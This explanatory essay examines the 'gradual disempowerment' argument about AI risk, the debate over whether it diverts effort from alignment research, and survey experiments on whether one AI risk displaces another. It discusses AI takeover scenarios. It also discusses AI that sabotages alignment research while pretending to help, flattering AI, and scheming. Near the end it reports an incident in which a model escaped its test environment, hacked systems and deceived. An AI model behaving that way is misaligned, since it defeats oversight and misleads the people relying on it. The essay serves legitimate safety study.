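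Greenblatt also worked out what would happen if alignment were not solved. Here A and B are AI companies, and B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. B pauses for a month to work on alignment, so it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 1/3. If the month's work has a 50% chance of succeeding, the humans in B end up in control with a probability of 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. That is a third of the 1/2 chance they would have if alignment were already solved.

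The numbers are invented, but they show how much of Greenblatt's optimism depends on someone having already done the alignment work. Greenblatt suggested that the real disagreement was about whether the alignment tax is one-time or recurring. B could survive a single month's delay, but if it had to pause again for each new generation of AI while A never did, its humans would eventually lose, even though they knew how to align every system they built. A co-author of the paper later described much the same worry. If making AI safe reduces its performance enough, competition may stop people from adopting a solution that exists, leaving misaligned AI in the world.

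### Whether smarter agents would cooperate

Duvenaud conceded more to Greenblatt than Krueger did, and agreed that alignment with designers' intentions might be enough. He thought this depended on how hard it would be to escape traps in which everyone does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. Things might be fine if coordination was easy, but if it was hard, people might walk into the trap "with eyes wide open".

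Another forum user argued that gradual disempowerment is exactly what "corrigibility" would solve. By this the user meant an AI that works as an extension of a person, as a prosthetic leg does, rather than carrying the person around like a sedan chair. The user admitted that this sort of corrigibility was still at the conceptual stage. Greenblatt agreed but pointed out that Duvenaud and his co-authors did not, and Duvenaud confirmed it. Duvenaud wrote that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives wouldn't necessarily be able to solve important collective action problems in people's favour. He wasn't certain of this, and said it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder when everybody becomes smarter at the same time.

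Duvenaud gave the example of local governments in an arms race, each with its own superhuman AI diplomat that does what its government wants. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. But they might also compete to make binding threats first, or adopt other exotic strategies that rule out a settlement. The less sophisticated diplomats might refuse a complicated power-sharing agreement because they feared it would still eventually disempower their side.

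In the other example, monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of them have human representatives who sincerely argue for their interests, but other people and organisations care only about their own growth and security. The representatives can see what is happening, but they can't always make money as freely as people with no monkeys to look after, so they become a small and fairly powerless group. Governments and companies keep taxing the forest or bidding for the land, until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell and then go broke paying rent.

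Duvenaud called this the closest simple analogy so far and invited readers to say where it failed. One weakness is that it isn't really a story about solved alignment, because many of the humans in it don't serve any monkey, and they do most of the damage. Greenblatt could accept the story and still say that the monkeys needed better alignment. The arms race is a better test, since all its diplomats are loyal, but it is much less clear that it ends with every human disempowered, because one government might win.

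Duvenaud and the critics disagree less than the paper suggests. Duvenaud has also described gradual disempowerment as perhaps "a subset or extension of the alignment problem", reasoning that AI aligned to a person or organisation would eventually start tackling gradual disempowerment for them. If so, progress on alignment also helps against gradual disempowerment.

### Obedience and wisdom

Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, was undecided about Greenblatt's argument. He reasoned that people don't want bad things to happen to them, so they would presumably ask their AI how to avoid them. But he also proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI that satisfies people's preferences will not create wisdom they lack.

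Hugo Chávez, for instance, could have consulted the world's best economists, who would all have said that price controls would be bad for Venezuela. He didn't ask, or didn't listen, and Byrnes saw no reason to expect a different result with an AI. Byrnes also considered the American officials who made it illegal to test people for COVID early in the pandemic. An AI would have advised against the ban if anyone had asked. But junior officials were more likely to ask about the standard procedure, and senior ones to ask how to avoid embarrassment, and an obedient AI would have helped them with those questions.

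Byrnes thought it was invalid to argue that if people end up miserable or dead, their AI can't have been aligned with them. People have conflicting wishes, such as to avoid causing trouble this year and to be alive in twenty years. An AI that respects the first wish is following its user's preferences even if the user dies as a result. Developers could train it to give more weight to wishes that people would endorse on reflection, but then the wisdom would come from the developers, and the AI would be steering its users as well as obeying them. Many researchers want obedient AI so that people can correct its mistakes, and training it to steer people would weaken that safeguard.

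Another commenter replied with a version of the strategy-stealing argument. The commenter argued that people who ignore good advice will lose influence but those who take it will keep theirs, so humanity as a whole would lose some control only once. If just 1% of people listened properly, humanity's control could shrink a hundredfold. The commenter noted that people differ in how much this would upset them, and hoped that those who listened would help the others improve.

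Byrnes returned to the point in a later reply, which appears in *All of Noosphere89's Comments + Replies*, and warned that people with obedient AI might not use it to spread wisdom or foresight at all. Byrnes added in brackets that this assumed "for the sake of argument" that we can solve the technical alignment problem. This caveat takes about twenty words and prevents the misreading. Byrnes also works on the technical problem, which shows that a person can take the "even if" argument seriously without thinking that the problem is solved.

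### Versions that depend on misalignment

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, later reviewed the paper in rough notes and concluded that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. Davidson could think of coherent scenarios in which everyone is disempowered even though alignment is solved, but guessed that they were about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

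Much of Davidson's reasoning resembles Greenblatt's. Davidson argues that if people stop earning wages, they can still own the assets that produce AI's income, and they can tax AI systems that earn their own money. That may make a small number of owners very rich, but it doesn't disempower them. Davidson also couldn't see how the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would all lose power. If alignment were solved, they would have truthful superintelligent assistants to warn them, and they would be few enough to make a deal.

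Kulveit answered that nominal control often doesn't translate into real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say over it. In an interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud similarly said that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. A commenter objected that British kings did not lose power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what could happen. On that reading, the monarchy's decline looks more like AI takeover than gradual disempowerment.

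Kulveit also said the debate needed a better definition of "alignment". Kulveit roughly meant an AI that does what its developer wants and approves, and that handles conflicts between those wants in a way that is "not egregiously bad". Gradual disempowerment could happen with such AI. If "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, Kulveit agreed that the scenario would require misalignment.

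Davidson disagreed even on Kulveit's modest definition, so their dispute was not only about a word. With AI like that, Davidson would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. A co-author of the paper then described leaders who accept a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over and does as it pleases. Davidson thought this story must involve misalignment, since the leaders could otherwise hand over to an AI that represented their interests. The co-author insisted that it did not, because people make bad long-term bargains even when their technology isn't faulty. The co-author also thought that depending on misalignment was "an extremely weak condition" anyway, since current systems aren't aligned.

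Davidson took more seriously a version of the scenario in which AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. It does well on work that people can check and worse on the rest, but competition pushes firms and governments to rely on it anyway. Davidson doubted that this intermediate level of alignment would last. Gradual disempowerment would take years, and during that time people would have millions of superintelligent AI systems working on alignment, thinking more than a hundred times faster than humans. If those systems were aligned well enough to make real progress, they would produce better-aligned successors, which would make further progress. If they weren't, they might sabotage the research while pretending to help, and the danger would again be AI that seeks power.

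Davidson acknowledged that the argument has gaps. An AI might not want to sabotage the research but also not be motivated to do it well, so its work would look good and achieve little. Or developers might know how to build truthful AI and choose not to sell it. Davidson tried to make the strongest case that disempowerment could happen even if alignment were solved. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies supply it. The companies can't admit to themselves that it isn't truthful, so even their owners have no honest adviser. Davidson found this case more convincing than expected, but still didn't consider it a large threat.

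Davidson's argument gives a strong reason to do near-term alignment work. A small difference in how well aligned the first AIs to do alignment research are could decide whether alignment improves or collapses, and people will have little chance to correct it later. A careless reader could miss this and take comfort in the idea that fairly well-aligned AI will finish the job, since today's systems already seem helpful and may be on the right path. Davidson did argue for postponing some research, but only research on gradual disempowerment.

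### A gradual failure of alignment

Davidson compared the intermediate version to the slower half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). In that half, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, and they neglect what they can't. For example, a police force might use AI to lower the number of reported crimes without reducing crime itself. In the other half, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

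The slow half looks a lot like gradual disempowerment from outside. Nobody stages a coup, and people keep delegating because it seems to work. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said people might be unable to stop once they have handed the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI employees would together form a system much more powerful than they are, which could prevent them from reversing the change. By then, almost all the actors in the world would be AI systems that didn't want it reversed.

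In Christiano's scenario, AI systems pursue targets that differ from what people want, so the slow catastrophe is a failure of alignment from the start. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar decline in which each system may do what its operator asked. Better alignment would prevent the catastrophe Christiano describes, or at least remove its main cause, but in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario it might only make AI more dependable for the organisations that use it.

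Researchers had already argued about this in 2021, when Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another until they no longer need people. Christiano replied that an aligned company could also be fully automated, join the same web and produce just as efficiently, and asked at what point it would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought that the AI systems in Critch's story had failed to serve their owners, which is misalignment in the usual sense. Greenblatt cited both replies four years later.

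A reader who compared Critch's production-web story with one of Christiano's suggested that Christiano's required failures of both coordination and alignment, and would be implausible if people greatly reduced either. Critch agreed, so even he accepted that much better alignment would make a catastrophe like Christiano's unlikely. The reader tentatively thought that technical researchers would do slightly more good by working on alignment, but that their interest in one subject or the other mattered more.

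### Neither side's case for dropping alignment

If Greenblatt and Davidson are right, the gradual scenario makes alignment more valuable, because solving alignment cheaply would prevent both takeover and most of the ways everyone could be gradually disempowered. People worried about gradual disempowerment should therefore want more alignment research. They might reasonably do less work on gradual disempowerment as a separate problem, whereas the slogan might lead readers to neglect alignment.

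Another critic of the paper reached this conclusion while being fairly optimistic about alignment. This critic expected that developers could prevent AI from lying egregiously if they wanted to, but put the chance of scheming by AI capable of replacing humans at perhaps 20%, and of serious lying without scheming at perhaps 10%. Together, these guesses imply a risk of more than 25%. The critic wanted people to work on this risk directly, because failure would be catastrophic in many more situations than the ones the paper describes.

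Kulveit, Krueger and Duvenaud think alignment is necessary but must be combined with better institutions and more cooperation. Abandoning it would make sense only if people were certain to lose their influence anyway, and would be no worse off losing it to AI that ignored their instructions than to AI that followed them. None of the three argued for that. Krueger's two teams, Duvenaud's diplomats and the monkeys' advocates would all be worse off if the AI or humans they relied on were also disloyal.

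One commenter in the discussion came closest to ranking the risks as the slogan might encourage, putting the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, or of extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy, at around 40%. The same person put the chance of scheming at 20%, and of takeover at perhaps 10% once developers had taken precautions. The commenter clearly judged the slower danger to be larger, but also complained that developers were promising to align powerful AI without knowing what kind of alignment was needed or whether they could achieve it in time.

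## Alignment researchers who set gradual disempowerment aside

If warnings about gradual disempowerment drew effort away from alignment, alignment researchers would be the obvious people to check, since they do that work. But in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a February 2025 forum post looking back on roughly a year and a half of conversations with them, Kulveit complained that "smart, thoughtful people" who could discuss other dangers from AI kept avoiding this one and often returned to the risks they already knew.

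Kulveit called the post "a subjective account". The paper's co-authors hadn't agreed to it, although they had sometimes noticed similar patterns. Kulveit didn't count the conversations, and had a stake in them because people weren't taking up the paper's argument. Kulveit later commented that the patterns seemed specific to the sort of people who use that forum, and that people elsewhere engage with the argument differently. The post is therefore some evidence about specialists, but almost none about people who read of the idea in the news.

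### Passing the problem along

Kulveit took the shell game comparison from the forum writer TsviBT. In a shell game, a con artist shuffles a pea between three shells, and the pea is never under the one the player picks. TsviBT had used the game to describe alignment plans in which the hard part always turns out to be somewhere other than the part under discussion.

Kulveit saw people do the same with society. When told that automation could destroy most people's economic power, they replied that the state would redistribute the money. When told that a state might care less about citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needed, they replied that democratic institutions and cultural values would prevent that. When Kulveit pointed out that culture might also drift once human minds were no longer its main carriers, they suggested there was perhaps an economic solution.

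Each reply is sensible on its own, since states do regulate economies and culture does influence states. But all three systems would weaken for the same reason: they would no longer need people. Each time someone relies on another system to fix the problem, the last one has more to correct. Kulveit met this reasoning most often among specialists in one of the systems. An economist, for example, may have an excellent model of markets that assumes the state will keep behaving as it does now. A commenter compared the result to the bystander effect, in which everyone assumes that somebody else will help.

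Kulveit described other people as flinching. A researcher might agree with the argument about jobs and then, instead of considering what would happen to the state, want to discuss whether machines would really outcompete people at giving massages. Others treated the argument as a familiar idea, such as a "multipolar scenario" (one with many powerful actors and no dominant one) or Christiano's story about AI systems that seek influence. Kulveit thought Greenblatt's popular comment on the paper was a bit like this, though not the best example.

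The idea of flinching should be used carefully. Someone who says that a new argument is really an old one may be avoiding it or may be right, and Kulveit offers no way to tell which from the outside. Greenblatt, for example, went on to defend the comparison at length, which does not look like avoidance.

Another response, from alignment researchers in particular, was that "either future aligned AIs will solve it or we are doomed anyway". On this view, alignment is the only problem worth working on now. The argument doesn't assume that alignment will be solved, since "we are doomed anyway" covers the case where it isn't.

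A commenter on the original paper argued that if an AI at least as capable as people at everything can't solve gradual disempowerment, people couldn't have solved it either, so they should work on something more tractable. This extends Greenblatt's point that people could ask an aligned AI for a warning. The commenter also gave the best objection, which is that companies will build whatever sells. Their AI might be superhuman at most paid work and still be poor at messy research questions with few past examples to learn from, and gradual disempowerment may be one of those questions.

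### Institutional reasons

Kulveit suspected that institutions were partly responsible. The founders of the leading AI companies worried about power and technical risks, not macroeconomics, and made most of their plans when dealing with those worries seemed enough. It isn't in such a company's interest for its researchers to dwell on a danger that could remain even if everything the company builds works as intended.

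Kulveit's example was *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei describes in some detail what AI could do for biology, including preventing Alzheimer's disease. He gives far less detail about the economy, where he acknowledges that the present system will stop making sense and that society will need to discuss what to do about it. Kulveit liked the essay's positive vision but found its optimism forced in places.

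Over two years, Duvenaud also asked many people at the major AI companies, including founders, what a good future would look like after AI could do everything people can. Almost none had thought about it much, and he never heard of a plan that went far beyond solving alignment while avoiding an arms race. The closest he found to such a plan was a checklist by the researcher Sam Bowman, which hardly mentions power, the state or what people would do.

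Greenblatt agreed that the companies don't really have plans, but his explanation was less pointed. He said that careful thinking about the far future is hard to do and to check, and may not be very useful when so much is uncertain. If so, the companies have neglected the whole subject of life after advanced AI, including gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit thought that people outside the companies faced similar pressures, because careers, grants and friendships in AI safety are built around established ways of thinking about risk. Gradual disempowerment calls for different expertise. Kulveit guessed that fewer than ten economists took it seriously, and interdisciplinary projects are hard to fund. (One commenter replied that the shortage of economists didn't matter, since academic economics has almost no influence on governments' AI policies.) Kulveit didn't accuse individual researchers of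 making bad choices, and ended by admitting "I don't know what's really going on here".

### Simpler explanations

Several commenters thought Kulveit's explanation was too complicated. The bluntest objected to the "psychoanalysing" and argued that most people hear a short summary, think it is wrong, and don't trust the author enough to spend time on the details. The commenter added that this will look like avoidance to the author whether or not the argument is good. Kulveit answered that most people ignore most arguments, but that the post was about people who had engaged with this one.

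Another commenter blamed lack of time. Kulveit thought the paper's introduction took at most ten minutes to read, but the commenter said they might see 100 fairly interesting links in a day and couldn't give ten minutes to each. They predicted that improving the arguments by 50% would win few extra readers, whereas a strong recommendation from someone prestigious would win many.

Persuading readers may not change what they do, either. A third commenter admitted to strongly supporting many ideas online and never mentioning them again, for lack of time to work on them. If that is typical, most people who are fully persuaded by a paper on gradual disempowerment will carry on with what they were already doing. That limits how much effort the warning could divert from alignment, even among readers who misunderstand it.

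Another explanation was that the risk seemed vague. One reader guessed that researchers consciously prefer to focus on dangers that seem more real and come with clearer things to do, and would defend that preference if asked. This reader wanted Kulveit to work through what a state might look like in five years. The reader noted that people who are pessimistic about aligning individual systems once had the same trouble, and had to work out detailed examples of failure because their abstract arguments didn't persuade people.

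The most useful comment came from a technical alignment researcher who hadn't read the paper but had spent months thinking about similar arguments. The researcher considered them important and didn't know how to refute them, but had plenty of ideas for alignment and none for gradual disempowerment. The researcher noticed "an impulse to dismiss" gradual disempowerment to justify continuing to work on alignment, but decided to continue anyway and suggested that other people consider switching.

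That is only one person's account, but it directly describes how the warning affected their choice of work, and it is evidence against the distraction hypothesis. The researcher believed that people might lose control even if alignment were solved, but thought alignment research was going "pretty productively" and took that as a reason to stay. Someone with both beliefs seems especially likely to conclude instead that alignment will be solved without their help.

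### The case for waiting

Davidson, who thought the most convincing versions of the scenario depended on misalignment or ended in power concentration, also had a reason to postpone work on it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people have to prepare in advance for an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup, because by the time one becomes apparent it may be too late to respond, and whoever is seizing power will resist. Gradual disempowerment would unfold over a longer period, so people could study it as it happened, with help from powerful AI. If everyone was losing power, everyone would also have a strong incentive to stop it.

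A reader of the original paper reached a similar conclusion from the size of the field. The reader estimated that the world spends less than 0.1% as much on AI safety as on making AI more capable, and argued that such a small field should work on problems nobody else will get the chance to work on. Most people would learn about a sudden betrayal by AI only after it had happened, whereas millions would see gradual disempowerment happening and could work on it then. The reader thought that between 1% and 10% of the AI safety community should work on gradual disempowerment.

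The reader also imagined a small group in 1990 that foresaw the fake news and democratic backsliding of around 2020. With $100 million a year and a mediocre reputation, the group probably couldn't have prevented them. But the reader acknowledged that people in 2020 couldn't fix these problems either, despite seeing them every day, so the example casts doubt on acting late as well as on acting early.

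Kulveit's reply to people who would leave the problem to future AI also applies to Davidson's argument. The superintelligent AI that is supposed to help will probably be the product of a powerful company or government, not "a faithful representative of you, personally, run in your garage". By then, weaker AIs will have spread through that organisation, made people less relevant to it and changed its incentives, so the organisation instructing the superintelligent AI will be different from the one we know today.

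Suppose a finance ministry replaces most of its analysts with AI, and a few years later most of its revenue comes from AI companies. It then commissions a far more capable system to plan the country's economy. The officials who might have asked for a plan that kept people influential have left, and those who remain answer to the companies that pay the taxes. The new system can follow its instructions perfectly and still leave people with less influence.

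In the exchange over *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit pressed Davidson to specify whom a government's AI would serve. Kulveit argued that officials would end up rubber-stamping the AI's decisions if it served the state as a whole. If it served one person, such as the president, the country would be moving from a republic toward a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't foresee the problem and adjust the AI's goals.

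People might not resist gradual disempowerment because they would have lost the ability to. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* describes a 2026 paper in which Subramanyam Sahoo extends Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Sahoo argues that people delegate to AI because they are less efficient than it is, that their own abilities decline as a result, and that they become less and less able to resist.

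Another answer is that people would see the problem but fail to act. One of Kulveit's co-authors told Davidson that this was already happening, because the AI arms race was "burning the commons every day" and showed no sign of stopping. Davidson, trying to make the best case for the other side, had described a similar scenario in which some people give accurate warnings but others treat them as attacks on their status. Countries might also want a treaty but be unable to enforce it. One country's AI would have to inspect the training data and code of another's to confirm that it would keep a promise, and the second country would refuse because it didn't trust the inspector.

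Davidson still thought that changes on this scale were unlikely, but conceded that AI advisers might not give enough warning of a relative loss, in which people survive but get a much worse future than they could have had. This weakens the case for waiting, because a relative loss is also the hardest kind for people to see for themselves.

The case for waiting depends on how quickly institutions would lose the ability to correct themselves, and neither side has much evidence about that. Some of the work can't wait in any case, because people will only be able to tell that their influence has fallen if somebody has measured it beforehand.

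### How much alignment is worth if both risks are real

A short calculation shows how much less a reader who believes both warnings might reasonably value alignment work. The numbers are made up for illustration and don't come from Kulveit or Davidson.

Let T be the chance of AI takeover, and let D be the chance of gradual disempowerment if there is no takeover. D only matters in the fraction of cases, 1 − T, in which takeover doesn't happen. (Kulveit agrees that gradual disempowerment is most relevant if a rapid loss of control doesn't come first.) The total risk is

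T + (1 − T)D.

With T = 0.2 and D = 0.4, this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. The table shows what different kinds of work would save.

| Work | T | D | Total risk | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.52 | – |
| Cuts T by 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Cuts D by 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Cuts both by 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.4475 | 0.0725 |

Cutting T by 0.05 lowers the total risk by only 0.03 because, in some of the cases where a takeover is prevented, people are gradually disempowered instead. The higher D is, the less alignment work lowers the total risk, but it still helps unless D is 1.

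Suppose a reader has never heard of gradual disempowerment and so puts D at 0. Cutting T by 0.05 is then worth the full 0.05. If the reader raises D to 0.4 after reading a persuasive paper, the same alignment work is worth 0.03, which is 40% less, even though the reader still thinks takeover is just as likely. Moving some effort to gradual disempowerment would be a reasonable response.

A second reader misreads the words "even if alignment is solved" to mean that it nearly is, and lowers T to 0.02. This reader thinks that removing the risk of takeover would lower the total risk by only 0.012, while cutting D by 0.05 would lower it by 0.049. But both readers might apply for the same job, so a survey of career changes wouldn't show the difference between them.

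The last row of the table matters most to the dispute over whether alignment would be enough. If alignment work cuts both risks by 0.05, it saves 0.0725, well over twice as much as when it only prevents takeover. Even a small effect on D would be important, because alignment work that cuts T by 0.05 and D by about 0.012 saves as much as work that cuts D alone by 0.05. Greenblatt and Davidson expect good alignment to prevent most cases in which everyone is disempowered, so on their view the first reader should probably stay in alignment.

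### What the formula leaves out

The table compares equal cuts, but they may not be equally hard to make. The alignment researcher with no ideas about gradual disempowerment might spend a year on it and reduce D by 0.01, which would save only 0.008. To match the 0.03 from alignment work, the researcher would have to reduce D by 0.0375. But so few people have worked on gradual disempowerment that someone with the right background might make easy progress.

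Duvenaud suggested that alignment and gradual disempowerment might need somewhat different skills. A specialist in looking for deception inside neural networks may have little to offer on tax policy. A political scientist who takes up gradual disempowerment was probably never going to work on alignment, so hiring one takes nothing from alignment research except perhaps the money for the salary.

The formula also ignores deadlines, which are the main point of Davidson's argument. Suppose a team can work on one problem now and the other later. If it starts with alignment, it cuts T by 0.05. By the time it turns to gradual disempowerment, the institutions have changed, as Kulveit fears, and it cuts D by only 0.02. The combined risk falls by 0.047. If the team starts with gradual disempowerment and is then too late to reduce the risk of takeover, the combined risk falls by 0.04. So Davidson's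 order can be better even if Kulveit is largely right about institutions. But if late alignment work could still cut T by 0.03, starting with gradual disempowerment would reduce the combined risk by 0.0595, and Kulveit's order would be better.

The formula also treats takeover and gradual disempowerment as equally bad. Many people would disagree, since disempowered people might still live comfortably. If gradual disempowerment were half as bad as takeover, cutting T by 0.05 would be worth 0.04 and cutting D by 0.05 would be worth 0.02, which would reverse the order in the table.

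Finally, the formula treats T as independent of how much power people have already given up. Kulveit thinks the gradual problem "makes the risk of coups go up". A reader asked whether this meant coups by people using AI or by AI itself. Only the second kind belongs in T. If work that cut D by 0.05 also cut T by 0.02, it would save 0.053 instead of 0.04.

Keeping people useful might also make misaligned AI less dangerous. A commenter on Davidson's notes argued that if the economy still needed people, even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic. Someone replied that even the worst governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and thought citizens have this protection only while their governments need them.

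## Survey experiments on whether one AI risk displaces another

Kulveit's conversations suggest how some researchers react to hearing about a second risk, but not how common the reaction is or what causes it. People who seek out articles on gradual disempowerment may already think differently about alignment from people who don't. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning articles at random, so that any later difference between the groups must come from the reading or from chance.

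Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments to test the usual form of the distraction hypothesis, that talk of human extinction makes people care less about the harm AI does today. They preregistered their predictions and planned analyses for all three before collecting any data.

### The headline experiments

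The 10,800 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned people in each study to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate dangers, and the third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

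To measure "capability" in Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. They came to suspect that people's answers mixed how likely a problem was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3 they measured capability, likelihood and impact.

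The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed the ratings.

| Risk and rating | Study and scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential, capability | 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| Existential, capability | 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | <0.005 | 0.01 |
| Existential, capability | 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate, capability | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
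| Immediate, capability | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Immediate, capability | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate, likelihood | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate, likelihood | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate, impact | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 |
| Immediate, impact | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Reading headlines about existential threats made people think AI more capable of causing them. Most of the changes in ratings of immediate harms were also increases, whereas distraction would have lowered them. The exception was Study 2, in which people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop did not recur in Study 3.

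In Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of which headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

### What the mixed results can rule out

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and if all 69 effects were absent, about three or four tests would still give a value below 0.05 by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). Adjusting a P value raises it to account for the number of tests.

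The adjustment matters most for the drop in perceived impact, raising its P value from below 0.005 to 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold. Because 0.051 is nearly the same evidence as 0.049, missing the threshold so narrowly is not a good reason to dismiss the drop. A better reason to doubt it is that a larger study did not find it.

However, Study 3 doesn't rule out a small drop. Its estimate and P value imply a 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, of about −0.18 to +0.40 points, which excludes a drop of 0.42. The simple average of the two studies is a drop of about 0.16, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way.

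The two estimates also differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant in that study rated one randomly chosen immediate risk, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might have contributed to the gap.

The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say only that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes likewise says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Still, if existential headlines made people much less worried about immediate harms, experiments this large would very probably have shown it.

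### Why the result transfers poorly to alignment

The worry about the phrase "even if alignment is solved" is that readers may think alignment has been solved. A headline about extinction may draw attention away from bias, misinformation or job loss, but it doesn't imply that those problems have been fixed. Readers could form a false belief about alignment while paying as much attention to it as before, and none of the ratings in the three experiments would detect that.

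The experiments also tested whether worry about a distant danger displaces worry about nearer ones. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about the study, pointed out that this doesn't show whether near-term worries reduce concern about extinction, and wanted research on that question.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found the result unsurprising, since explaining a new danger of something rarely makes its other dangers less scary. But Mowshowitz saw "a real version of this problem" among the existential risks themselves, where people fix on one disaster and plan around it even when the plan makes another more likely. For example, those who worry most about centralised power often assume that developers will be able to make AI do what they want. This assumption is very close to the misreading of the gradual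 disempowerment argument, although Mowshowitz was describing people worried about concentrated power and gave no figures.

The participants were also members of the public, not researchers or funders. Another commenter on the post thought the finding was plausible for people who knew the subject only superficially, but had seen people strongly committed to one camp dismiss the other camp's concerns. Participants read the headlines only once, and someone who encounters the same phrase in articles, podcasts and talks for a year might react differently.

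Public opinion may also have changed since 2024. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that finding from a September poll, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports another poll in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. Headlines about extinction may have less effect on people who already worry about it.

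### Message tests that mention loss of control

*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M. (October 2025), covers risks closer to gradual disempowerment and misalignment. It describes a survey for the website Clearer Thinking in which 403 Americans rated 16 worries about AI from 0 to 4. One worry was "ceding of more and more control to AIs", defined as automated systems taking over more functions of society and leaving people with less agency. This is close to gradual disempowerment, and it ranked seventh. Concentration of power ranked fifth, and superintelligence, whose longer description included the problem of controlling such systems, ranked thirteenth. Many of the differences in the middle of the list were small enough to be due to chance.

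Americans seem to worry about the slow loss of control at least as much as they worry about the kind of AI that most concerns alignment researchers. But the ranking doesn't show that one worry displaces another. People who were more worried about one item tended to be more worried about the rest, with an average correlation of 0.48. This means that some people worry more than others, but it doesn't show how reading an article changes a person's views.

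The survey also included an experiment in which about half the participants saw a one-sentence definition of each worry, while the others saw a longer description with examples. The longer text raised average concern by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. If several paragraphs about a danger barely change how worried people are, a single "even if" clause may also have little effect.

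The same data could provide a small test of displacement. Participants saw the worries one at a time in random order, so about half must have rated ceding control before superintelligence, and the rest after it. If thinking about the first reduces concern about the second, the early group should rate superintelligence lower. With around 200 people on each side, though, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting only a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers vary.)

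Campaigners have tested messages to find out which ones make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a pool of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best and those about existential risk did worst. The messages covered six themes, none of which was gradual disempowerment. The method also can't detect displacement, because it only ranks the messages against one another.

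Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which people reacted to a script about AI risk. The script began with current problems such as job losses and moved on to catastrophe. In the first round, participants tended to see the catastrophic part as speculation, and warnings from the heads of AI companies did little to persuade conservatives. Engagious then replaced those warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Many people in the second round were horrified, and the later dangers no longer seemed implausible to them.

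That incident was a failure of alignment, so a script that opens with jobs can evidently leave people worried about disobedient AI. But no group heard about the incident without the opening about jobs, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds. So the opening may have prepared listeners for the rest of the script or slightly reduced its effect.

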